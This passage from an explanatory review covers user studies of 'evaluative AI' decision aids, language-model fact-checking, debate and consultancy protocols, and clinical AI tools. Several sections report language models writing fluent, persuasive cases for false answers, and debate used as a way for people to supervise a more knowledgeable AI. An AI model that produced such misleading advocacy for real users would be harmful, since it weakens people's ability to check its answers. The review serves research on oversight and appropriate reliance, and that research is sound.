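| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Contrary to Kornowicz's predictions, the evaluative group didn't make the best decisions, take the longest or find the task most demanding. Brier scores didn't differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.154), and neither did ratings of mental effort. The evaluative group was about ten seconds slower per case than the unaided group, but slightly faster than the two groups that had the evidence on screen from the start.

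Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group (63%) opened the evidence in every round. These people usually opened both lists within a few seconds of each other, so there is little sign that they formed a view and then looked for evidence to test it.

The evaluative group came last, but this is weak evidence that the design does harm. The evidence-only group, which had the same lists without having to click to open them, came second. If people in the evaluative group who opened the lists had done as well as the evidence-only group, and the others as well as the unaided group, the evaluative group would have scored about 0.19. Two buttons seem unlikely to explain the whole difference between that and its actual score, so some of it is probably bad luck.

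However, the experiment doesn't show that the designs are equally good. The gap between the best and worst groups is about three times its standard error, based on the averages and spreads in the paper. That would usually count as a real difference, but the evidence is weaker here because this is the largest of ten possible gaps and Kornowicz's planned test compared ranks rather than averages. The *p*-value of 0.154 also includes a correction for testing several hypotheses. If he corrected for the three main ones, the uncorrected value would be about 0.05. The experiment therefore seems to give evaluative AI no support, but it leaves open whether evaluative AI is worse than a plain probability.

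Participants also described how they had made their decisions. In the unaided group, 92% mentioned at least one characteristic, such as a university degree, compared with 55% in the evaluative group and 66% of those who saw only a recommendation. Kornowicz thinks people with an AI relied on it for part of their thinking. That may be right, but they may also have mentioned fewer characteristics because they could write about the AI instead. The evaluative group named the fewest characteristics per person (1.6, against 3.1 in the unaided group), even though the design is supposed to keep people's attention on the case.

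### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | three | two |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Cases the model got right | 6 of 12 | 15 of 20 |
| Form of the recommendation | a price band | a probability |
| Evidence in the evaluative group | one band shown at first, others from a menu | hidden until the person clicked |
| What earned the bonus | nine or more right answers | accurate probabilities |
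| Unaided control | no | yes |

The model's accuracy probably matters most. In the house-price experiment the model was wrong half the time, so anything that made people less likely to follow it was bound to seem helpful. If it had been right on nine of the 12 houses and the error rates had stayed the same, the recommendation and evaluative groups would have got almost exactly the same number right. The income model in Kornowicz's experiment was equally accurate, at 15 out of 20, so a tie there is roughly what we would expect from Le and colleagues' figures.

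Kornowicz also compared evaluative AI with a stronger alternative, which showed the AI's prediction as a percentage. In Le and colleagues' recommendation group, only the bars distinguished a near-certain "medium" from a doubtful one. A person who sees "73%" can tell that the prediction is far from certain, and can copy the number onto the slider. Someone who copied it for all 20 people in the sample would score 0.178, better than the unaided average of 0.200, without having to think about anyone's income.

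With only two answers, an evaluative screen also has less to add, because a single pair of lists covers both. An explanation-only screen would show the same lists without the headings. The two ways of withholding a recommendation are therefore nearly the same here, whereas with three price bands they led to very different rates of under-reliance. Kornowicz's experiment couldn't test the effect of comparing several answers, which seems to be what helped Le and colleagues' evaluative group most.

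Kornowicz's experiment could also easily have missed a small benefit. He recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, but each had only four cases, so their scores varied a lot. By a rough calculation, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was about 0.05 or larger. Le and colleagues found a gap of 0.023 between the recommendation and evaluative groups. The AI's own score was only 0.022 better than the unaided group's, so people had little to gain from it unless they combined it with their own knowledge.

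Le and colleagues did not test an unaided group, so we can't tell how many of the 12 houses people would have got right by themselves. If they would have got seven right, the evaluative screen didn't help and the recommendation made people do worse. That would be a reason to prefer the evaluative screen to the recommendation, at least with a model this poor, but not a reason to use either.

Kornowicz suggests some other explanations. Le and colleagues' evaluative group began each house with the evidence on the "low" band already on screen, which might have influenced them. He also thinks estimating income is more objective and realistic than judging whether a house price is low, medium or high. Neither point obviously favours one design over another.

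### Where is the ship going?

Goal recognition means working out what someone is trying to do from what they have done so far. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (2025), Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, including Miller, built an evaluative system for goal recognition and tested it with 275 people.

The system starts with a planning program that finds the best route to each possible goal. After each move, the program finds, for each goal, the best route that includes all the moves so far and compares it with the original route. The bigger the detour, the lower the probability the system gives that goal. The weight of evidence for a goal is the change in its log odds since the start.

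The paper's example is a car that could be going to a park, a gas station or a supermarket, all equally likely at first. The first two moves fit all three, so every weight is zero. When the car then turns right, away from the park, the park's weight drops to −0.33 and the other two rise to 0.22. Two moves later, the car has passed the turning for the gas station. By the end, the weights are 0.64 for the supermarket, −0.11 for the gas station and −0.76 for the park. The supermarket's probability has risen from 33% to about 49%.

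Showing every weight after every move would be too much to read, so the system picks at most one supporting move and one opposing move for each goal. The supporting move is the one after which the goal's weight is highest, and the opposing move is the one that lowers the weight most. These rules are inconsistent because only the second measures how much a move changed the weight. Each weight is a running total, so the highest one tends to come late in the journey, however little evidence the last move added. For the supermarket, the system picks the final move, although the previous move raised the weight about twice as much (0.25 versus 0.13).

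In the experiment, participants looked at maps of ships that might be fishing illegally. They estimated how likely each ship was to be heading for each of three ports, then decided whether to send the coast guard. One group saw the port the AI predicted, with an explanation. A second group also saw the AI's probability for each port. The evaluative group saw the selected evidence for and against each port. Each person judged six scenarios, two simple and four complex, and the AI was right half the time.

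On the first three scenarios, the evaluative group predicted the port less accurately than people who saw a plain prediction, but on the last three it was more accurate. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that a plain prediction works better in simple cases and evaluative AI in complex ones. But the third scenario was one of the complex ones, and the evaluative group did worse on it. The researchers suggest that people found it easier than intended. The AI may instead have been right on the first three scenarios and wrong on the last three. A plain prediction would then help people when the AI was right and mislead them when it was wrong, regardless of how complex the scenarios were.

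The evaluative group did better than the group that saw a prediction with probabilities on only one of six scenarios, and that result is borderline. The *p*-values in the paper match one-sided tests, which test for a difference in only one direction. On an ordinary two-sided test, the *p*-value here would be just above 0.05. So most of the advantage over a plain prediction disappears once the prediction comes with probabilities, which fits what Kornowicz found.

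The results for the coast guard decision showed no clear pattern. The evaluative group did better than both other groups on one scenario and better than one of them on another, but worse than the plain-prediction group on two.

When people predicted the port, the evaluative screen reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance compared with both other groups, the same trade-off as with house prices. The over-reliance measure again counts any wrong answer given when the AI was wrong, and the study had no unaided group. The reliance results for the coast guard decision are hard to interpret because the paper calls a difference in over-reliance with a *p*-value of 0.02 not significant, and one in under-reliance with a *p*-value of 0.11 marginally significant.

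People who saw the probabilities took about 15% longer than the evaluative group, and those who saw a plain prediction took about the same time as the evaluative group. Alshehri and colleagues think the evaluative group may have saved time by using the evidence to confirm what they already thought, without properly considering every goal. That would be close to the fixation that Miller designed evaluative AI to prevent. The evidence may also have been quick to read, since there were only one or two pieces per goal. The evaluative group rated the system as less predictable than the other groups did, and rated its explanations as less satisfying and less complete than the plain-prediction group did.

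### How much evidence people ask for

In the most recent of the four experiments, Benk and Miller gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Participants did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without. The AI's answers, generated beforehand with the language model GPT-4, were right 70% of the time. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

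The five groups had similar Brier scores. With an AI this accurate, that is again roughly what the house-price figures would lead us to expect. But Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before they would say that a theme was present, using signal detection theory. This separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how willing they are to say "yes". If *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and *Z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

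$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

Here *d′* is the ability to tell real themes from false ones, and *c* is the threshold for saying "yes". For example, one person accepts 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones, while another accepts 50% of real themes and 15% of false ones. Both have a *d′* of about 1.0, so they are about equally good at the task. But *c* is zero for the first person and about 0.5 for the second, who is more cautious and so misses more real themes but accepts fewer false ones.

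Seeing a recommendation lowered people's thresholds (*c*). Compared with the unaided group, *c* was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an explanation as well, and 0.21 lower with the tools for exploring alternatives. In the aided group with no recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which wasn't a significant difference. *d′* didn't differ significantly between groups. It improved in every group between the practice and test rounds, and most in the aided group with no recommendation.

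Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", because a study that looked only at accuracy would miss it. Whether it is harmful depends on the task. The unaided group's threshold was about 1.16, which is very cautious, so people working alone rejected many real themes. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and real themes are as common as false ones, the best threshold is zero, and the recommendations moved people towards it. A forensic analyst trying to match a suspect, however, has good reason to stay cautious, because a false match could lead to a false accusation.

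The difference in threshold between the evidence-only group and the group that saw a bare recommendation was 0.10, with standard errors of about 0.06, so it could be due to chance. The difference between the evidence-only group and the group that saw a recommendation with an explanation was 0.25, which is much harder to attribute to chance. People who could explore alternatives alongside a recommendation had about the same threshold as those who saw a bare recommendation, so a hybrid system may not preserve the caution people show when they work alone.

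People who were given no recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. This was the largest increase in decision time in the four experiments.

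## What changes when a language model writes the evidence?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a fluent case for almost any answer, including a false one. If you ask a chatbot for reasons to suspect melanoma, it will usually produce some, whether or not the lesion looks like melanoma. The bars on a weight-of-evidence screen, by contrast, come from a calculation, so a finding counts towards melanoma only if it is more common in the cases the diagnostic model classifies as melanoma than in the rest.

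In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, for example, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to explain why a claim was true and, separately, why it was false. The claim, which was true, was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. To support the claim, ChatGPT pointed out that Neptune has 14 known moons. To refute it, ChatGPT cited the same 14 moons as a contradiction and argued that more than one spacecraft must have visited, because people had discussed future missions.

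When a claim is either true or false, weights of evidence can't count the same fact in favour of both answers, because whatever supports "true" counts against "false" by exactly the same amount. The weights can still mislead people, as they did with the expensive house that everyone in Le and colleagues' evaluative group called "medium", but those weights at least reflected what the model had learned. Nothing similar ensures that a chatbot's paragraph is more convincing when the evidence is stronger.

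Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a chatbot's explanation describes why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. To get explanations of wrong answers for an experiment, they asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was right. The replies were much like the ones it gave when they asked only the question.

A system built on a language model can avoid giving a verdict by showing passages from a source without comment, writing arguments for and against each answer, or asking the user questions.

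### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

Si and colleagues compared two of these with a stated answer. They gave 80 crowd workers 20 claims each, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to fool others. They split the workers into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had picked out. The third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and the fourth saw its arguments for and against each claim, side by side, without a verdict. The fifth saw the paragraphs, the verdict and the explanation. ChatGPT based its verdicts, explanations and arguments on the same ten paragraphs, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

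| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

(The figures marked "about" are estimates from the other two columns.)

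Each claim had only two possible answers, so people who got a claim wrong when ChatGPT did had given the same answer as ChatGPT. This over-reliance occurred 65% of the time with the verdict and 44% with the two-sided arguments. The unaided group gave the same wrong answers 51% of the time, so the two-sided arguments seem to have removed the harm that the wrong verdicts did.

But people with two-sided arguments did 14 percentage points worse on claims where ChatGPT's verdict was right, and 21 points better where it was wrong. At those rates, the arguments would beat a stated verdict only if ChatGPT were wrong on more than 40% of claims. The same calculation for the house-price experiment gives a little over 20%, so replacing a recommendation with two-sided evidence hurt people's performance more here.

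The plain Wikipedia paragraphs protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes about as well as the two-sided arguments did, and people who read the paragraphs got more of the other claims right. But they took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who read the verdict and explanation.

These are early results from a small experiment. Each participant saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT got wrong, and ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 from the summer of 2023.

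### How a second argument helps or misleads

Participants' comments show why two-sided text can help. In about 42% of the comments that Si and colleagues analysed, people said they had compared the two sides and chosen the more convincing one. One thought the supporting case seemed forced. In another 27%, people noticed that both sides pointed to the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes stated that a claim was true in the paragraph that was supposed to refute it, which strongly suggested there was little to say against it.

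So the arguments helped partly because ChatGPT was bad at writing false ones. A better model might make fewer of these mistakes, which would leave people with less to help them spot a false argument.

Two-sided text can also make a false answer look credible. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT ranked him third in its supporting paragraph and fifth, which is correct, in its opposing paragraph. Both paragraphs cited Wikipedia. A reader who had only the two paragraphs couldn't tell which one reported Wikipedia accurately, and some participants chose the wrong one.

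### Arguments about a story you haven't read

In two earlier experiments, people wrote the arguments instead of a language model. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and picked up to three short quotations to support it. They earned a bonus when someone chose the answer they had argued for, and it was five times as large for a wrong answer because that was harder.

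The researchers then gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds with each story to choose between the two answers. With the story alone, people were right on 63% to 70% of the questions, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Showing them the quotations for both answers as well raised accuracy to 72% to 74%. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not improve it further, with people getting 68% to 72% right.

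People were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Ignoring arguments that are wrong half the time is sensible, but it meant these workers didn't benefit from the good ones.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether arguments would help if each side answered the other. Writers added a rebuttal to each argument, and 16 carefully chosen judges had up to five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise gave no answer. Those who also saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of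 the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers changed the scoring to discourage guessing, the arguments made even less difference. None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a much better result with language models as the debaters. They wanted to know whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. For three rounds, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers to a question about a story, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. The human judges, who never saw the story, were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. People who can read the whole story get at least 89% right.

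In another version, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it. Judges were right 78% of the time. But the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer in half the cases, so it was much less reliable than an ordinary recommendation would be. A language model that could read the stories answered 92.5% of similar questions correctly, so people who copied its answers might have beaten the debate judges. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that the model's answer is right. The experiment supports debate more as a defence against a one-sided advocate than as a replacement for a good recommendation.

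Debate worked for Khan and colleagues but not for Parrish and colleagues, probably in part because the two studies compared it with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues' judges could read some of the story, and even the groups without arguments saw quotations chosen to support each answer. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had neither, so the gain from 60% to 88% includes whatever the quotations contributed. Quotations may also explain some of debate's advantage over consultancy, since a consultant has no reason to quote anything that supports the other answer. The studies also differed in their judges, as Khan and colleagues trained theirs and kept only 21 of the original 30.

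On this reading, much of the benefit comes from finding and showing people the right passages for each side, and the argument around them matters less. That would also fit Si and colleagues' result that people did at least as well with plain Wikipedia paragraphs as with ChatGPT's two-sided summary of them.

### Persuasive and false

Two-sided text works only if a true case tends to be more convincing than a false one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that this depends on what the reader already believes. When people were unsure of the answer, language models were as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. The models were less persuasive in arguing for falsehoods when people were already confident of the truth.

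Most people who consult an AI do so because they are unsure. In these experiments, people were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Arguing for the truth also gave language models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders. The researchers suggest this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

In a study of deceptive AI explanations, researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that people who were confident in their own knowledge were sometimes influenced more by the misleading reasoning.

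Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and using another model to pick the most convincing. This made consultancy less accurate, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the right one. Debate became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more. If this holds generally, more persuasive writing helps readers who see both sides, though it can mislead those who see only one. But the judges in this part of the study were language models instructed to trust only quotations that the software had verified. Si and colleagues' participants had no verified quotations to help them check Joe Torre's ranking.

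These results are hard to apply to current models because the arguments in the two-sided experiments came from people, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4-Turbo. A newer model would probably give a wrong verdict less often, so showing the verdict would do less harm. It could also write a stronger case for the wrong side. However, it might be more likely to state that one side has little evidence, which would help the reader but also reveal which side the model favors.

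### Links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues looked for features of a chatbot's reply that help people notice when it is wrong. They asked 308 people factual questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants always saw an answer, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of hiding it. The researchers generated the material in the summer of 2024 with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, both running GPT-4o.

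| What came with the answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, as they did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews. Links helped people in both situations. If the AI had been right half the time, people would have answered about 53% of the questions correctly with links alone, 48% with an explanation alone and 45% with a bare answer. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to the links removed most of their benefit.

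People opened a link on only about 26% of the questions that had links, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. The links looked much the same whether the answer was right or wrong, so most of the improvement probably came from the fairly small number of people who checked them. This also means many people trusted the answer more just because it had links. Some wrote that links made the AI seem more credible.

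Contradictions helped as well. In one reply, the AI answered "yes" when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. When the AI's answer was wrong, people answered correctly 30% of the time if its explanation contradicted itself like this, and 17% of the time if the explanation was consistent. But only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so those three questions may have been easier. Designers also can't rely on contradictions, since a carefully written false explanation won't contain any.

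### Asking questions

A chatbot can also give the user a question to think about. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 204 people, who judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. For example, a statement might claim that a new tax caused crime because crime rose after the tax took effect. The chatbot could give the reader an explanation that the order of events doesn't prove the cause, or a question such as "If one thing happens before another, must it be the cause?"

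People who saw questions were better at spotting flawed statements than both people who had no help and people who saw the AI's explanations, even though the AI was always correct. But a question like this hints strongly at the answer, much as the fact about avocados did in Gajos and Mamykina's experiment. It might also make people more suspicious in general, which would help them spot flawed statements but also lead them to doubt sound ones. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, a summary of the project, adds that the questions made people want more information before deciding, which fits either interpretation.

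Questions did less well in a recent fact-checking experiment. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge 40 claims from the same collection that Si and colleagues used. Participants answered first and could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time. The advice came in eight styles, including a direct statement of the key facts, competing interpretations of the claim, and questions about missing evidence. Accuracy improved most with the direct statements and with step-by-step explanations of the reasoning. People liked the competing interpretations least, largely because they took too long.

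Even some deliberately misleading advice improved accuracy a little, perhaps because people who noticed something was wrong looked at the claim more carefully. But the researchers wrote all the advice by hand, and each style appeared with only five claims, which were the same for everyone, so a style could have done well because its claims were easy. Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and it doesn't show how well a language model would ask questions by itself.

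A chatbot's questions may help people learn more than they help with the immediate decision. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* describes a month-long study of 67 people, apparently the same one that *Verification Learning Theory* cites. Discussing news items with a chatbot raised people's accuracy on those items by about 21 percentage points, but they got no better at judging news on their own. The researchers analysed the conversations and found that people tended to do worse on their own after the chatbot had given the answer immediately, and better after it had asked focused questions and gone through the reasoning with them.

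The researchers didn't assign people to one style or the other, so we can't tell cause from effect. Someone who thinks carefully about the news may give longer, more thoughtful replies and so get more questions back.

A system can ask people questions and still show them a recommendation. *Questions* (2025) proposes a "reflection machine" that would ask people about their decision, including whether to accept the machine's recommendation. The paper describes the kinds of questions it could ask.

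Another approach is to let the user reason first and have the AI respond to that reasoning. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this design, which they call ExtendAI, with a more ordinary one that recommends what to do. Participants used both to make investment decisions. ExtendAI fit better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but it took more mental effort and gave them fewer new ideas.

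The shortage of new ideas could matter a lot in diagnosis. A doctor who explains why she suspects melanoma would get comments on her reasoning and might never think of carcinoma. A list of possible diagnoses would at least remind her of it.

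## Does it help experts in their own work?

There is little evidence yet that evaluative AI helps experts in their own work. Miller had experts in mind, such as the doctor in his skin-lesion example, but the four main experiments used members of the public. Studies of professionals, most of them in medicine, have tended either to collect clinicians' opinions of a tool or to measure their accuracy while they can see the AI's prediction. We therefore know a fair amount about how experts use evidence, but much less about how they perform without a prediction.

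### Nine infants in Trondheim

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* reports an 18-month study of a team in Trondheim, Norway, that was developing an AI system to predict cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder. The system analyses a three-minute video of a baby and gives a risk between 0 and 100%. Specialists usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until the child is one or two years old, and they depend heavily on intuition. One described getting a "gut feeling" from watching the child.

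Three clinicians tried the system on nine infants, and one researcher spent 73 hours watching them work. To avoid affecting the infants' treatment, the developers could show the prediction only after the clinicians had decided what to do next. The researchers interpret their findings using Miller's framework, but the system delayed its recommendation rather than withholding it.

The developers had assumed that clinicians would want to know how the AI worked. But the clinicians struggled to say what explanations would be useful when asked, so the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the first baby, the AI gave a risk of 1%, and the clinicians agreed without further discussion. For the second baby it gave 1% again, but this time the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs and wanted to see the child again in three months. One specialist,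 given the name Hanne by the researchers, asked whether she could see what in the video had led to the prediction.

The developers got the idea for their design from watching clinicians disagree. One clinician thought she saw signs of cerebral palsy in a video, but her two colleagues didn't. She played the same ten seconds three times, pointing at the screen, until they saw them too. None of them put into words what they were seeing. The developers then built a graph of the AI's predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts the AI rated as most risky.

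The clinicians first used the graph with the third baby, whose overall risk was 8%. The line rose near the end, so they replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist. This can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but without other signs it is usually a coincidence. Hanne said she could now compare what she saw with what the model detected.

The graph shows clinicians where to look but gives no reasons, so they judge the movement for themselves, much as the factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' experiment could check a marked spot on a circuit board. This works only for someone who can recognise the signs. Few clinicians outside Norway's largest hospitals can, which is one reason for building the system, so the graph would probably help least in the places that most need the AI.

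The study didn't measure whether the clinicians made better decisions, and nine infants would have been too few to show it. One in ten babies in the screening programme has cerebral palsy, so we would expect about one case among nine. A program that called every baby low-risk would have agreed with the clinicians slightly more often than the system being studied did. Two of the four researchers also took part in the study as informants, and one of them may benefit financially if the system is sold, though the other two collected and analysed the data.

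### What a disagreement is good for

The eighth baby was the only one on whom the AI and the clinicians clearly disagreed. The AI put the risk of cerebral palsy at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She replayed the video and then did a scored assessment of the baby's movements, and the baby scored poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the baby more closely.

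This is awkward for evaluative AI. Hanne looked again because the AI's answer differed from hers. Without a prediction on the screen, she would have known only that evidence for cerebral palsy was available, and a doctor who has just decided that a baby is healthy has little reason to open it. In Kornowicz's income experiment, more than a third of the evaluative group skipped the evidence at least once.

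Miller proposes that the program alert users when its prediction differs strongly from their answer, which would solve much of this problem. It would have alerted Hanne to the eighth baby without showing her a prediction for the others. But a doctor who knows how the system works would also learn from the absence of an alert that the program's prediction didn't differ strongly from her answer. In practice, the program would still give a recommendation, but only after the doctor had answered, and it would state the recommendation explicitly only when the difference was strong.

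A disagreement can also mislead. The researchers warn that a display like the graph may encourage clinicians to believe that the AI reasons as they do. Clinicians might then treat it almost as a colleague and, when it disagrees, assume they have overlooked something, even though the AI may be wrong. Hanne's reaction to the eighth baby fits this pattern. The AI's warning to her was a false alarm unless the child turned out to have cerebral palsy.

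### Two screens for skin cancer

Le and colleagues later studied skin-cancer diagnosis with participants who had a relevant background, which came closer to Miller's own example. *Domain 2*, an online supplement, describes the procedure. Participants first described their job and rated their experience of diagnosing skin cancer, from "no experience" to "expert". They then saw 16 magnified images of skin lesions, eight with a recommendation and eight with an evaluative screen, and for each image rated the likelihood of each of seven diagnoses from 0 to 100. Afterwards they answered four questions comparing the screens, on a scale from −5 (the recommendation is best) to 5 (the evaluative screen is best), and took part in an interview.

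Unlike the house-price experiment, this design lets the same person compare both approaches. It also measures performance separately from preference, since a doctor might diagnose more accurately with one screen but prefer the other. The design is better for studying how people use the evidence than for measuring accuracy, because with only eight images per screen, one more correct answer raises a person's score by 12.5 percentage points.

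The evidence came from visual patterns that the software detected in the image and converted into weights, as in *Visual Evaluative AI*. The study used seven patterns: reddish structures, irregular dots and globules, whitish veils, two kinds of "irregular pigmentation", "dark irregular pigmentation", and lines, which were hair. If the three forms of irregular pigmentation tend to occur together, a user who adds up the bars may count much the same observation three times.

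The hair is even odder, because Le and colleagues' earlier paper used it as an example of evidence that a doctor should ignore. A dermatologist would presumably ignore it here, but someone with less experience might not. The tutorial warns that the decision aid can find wrong evidence or give it the wrong weight, but participants need to know enough about skin cancer to recognise the mistake before that warning can help them.

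### Accuracy with the prediction in view

Other studies have measured how accurate clinicians are with an AI's help, but they compared ways of presenting the AI's prediction, which all the clinicians could see.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetrics doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without help, 65 with the AI's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with images the AI had seen in training. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The last improvement could easily be due to chance.

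Nearly all the benefit came from the prediction, which an evaluative system would hide. The AI's average error was 9.4 days, and the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its prediction every time. But they had no training in this task, because clinicians normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it, not by eye. The result is therefore better evidence about how experts handle an unfamiliar task than about how they do their own work.

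A larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, had 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors make diagnoses with help from an AI. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the doctors did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Explanations written by a language model were especially persuasive, and they raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong. The doctors resisted wrong advice better than the lay people did.

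The doctors did best with the answer and no reasons, which is almost the reverse of what Miller recommends. But this doesn't test his idea directly, because the explanations defended one diagnosis, while he proposes listing the evidence for and against several. The result also seems to conflict with Senoner and colleagues' finding that heatmaps made radiologists more accurate. A heatmap and a fluent paragraph may affect doctors differently, so there may be no single answer to whether explanations help.

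MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that people deferred more to the model if they saw an explanation before they could make their own diagnosis. This finding is more troubling for evaluative AI, because Miller assumes that a doctor will come to the program with a diagnosis in mind and use the evidence to test it. If she sees the evidence first, it may shape her diagnosis even if the prediction is hidden.

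Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and give an AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists did this and also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, whereas extra information that the AI didn't have did improve it.

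The second mistake can make an expert overconfident. Suppose a radiologist thinks pneumonia is as likely as not, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by four. The chance of pneumonia is now 80%. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, would also multiply the odds by four, so if she treats it as independent, she will put the chance at 94%. But if the prediction was based on the same shadow, it adds almost no new evidence, and she should stay close to 80%.

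Evidence could help with this. If the screen marks the shadow, she can see that the AI detected it too, and avoid counting it twice. She can't learn that from a bare prediction. This is a good reason to show experts the evidence, but not to hide the prediction. Hiding it would make little sense for people whose main problem is that they don't use it enough.

### What clinicians say they want

Interviews can show what clinicians would want from the evidence and when they expect to look at it, but not whether a design improves decisions.

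Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care in Australia about a program that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. Six of the 14 said that explanations matter more when the patient's condition or the decision is complex. One nurse said that choosing a patient's bed needs little explanation, unlike diagnosing a pneumonia that looks like another lung disease. The interviews suggested that explanations help most while clinicians are deciding whether to trust a new tool, and matter less once they know it well.

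This partly supports Miller, since a diagnosis with several plausible answers is the kind of decision he had in mind. But the clinicians were mostly guessing how they would behave. Eleven had used decision-support tools, none of them AI-driven, and the other three had no experience with computer-based ones.

Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians cases in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. In one case, the first method's main reason was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and the second method didn't list it. The clinicians weren't very concerned, as long as the alert was accurate.

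That attitude makes sense when clinicians need the alert and the reasons are an extra, but an evaluative screen gives them only the reasons. If one method shows breathing rate as the strongest evidence and another leaves it out, two doctors with the same patient could reach different conclusions. Every alert in the exercise was also correct, so the exercise couldn't show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for a false alarm.

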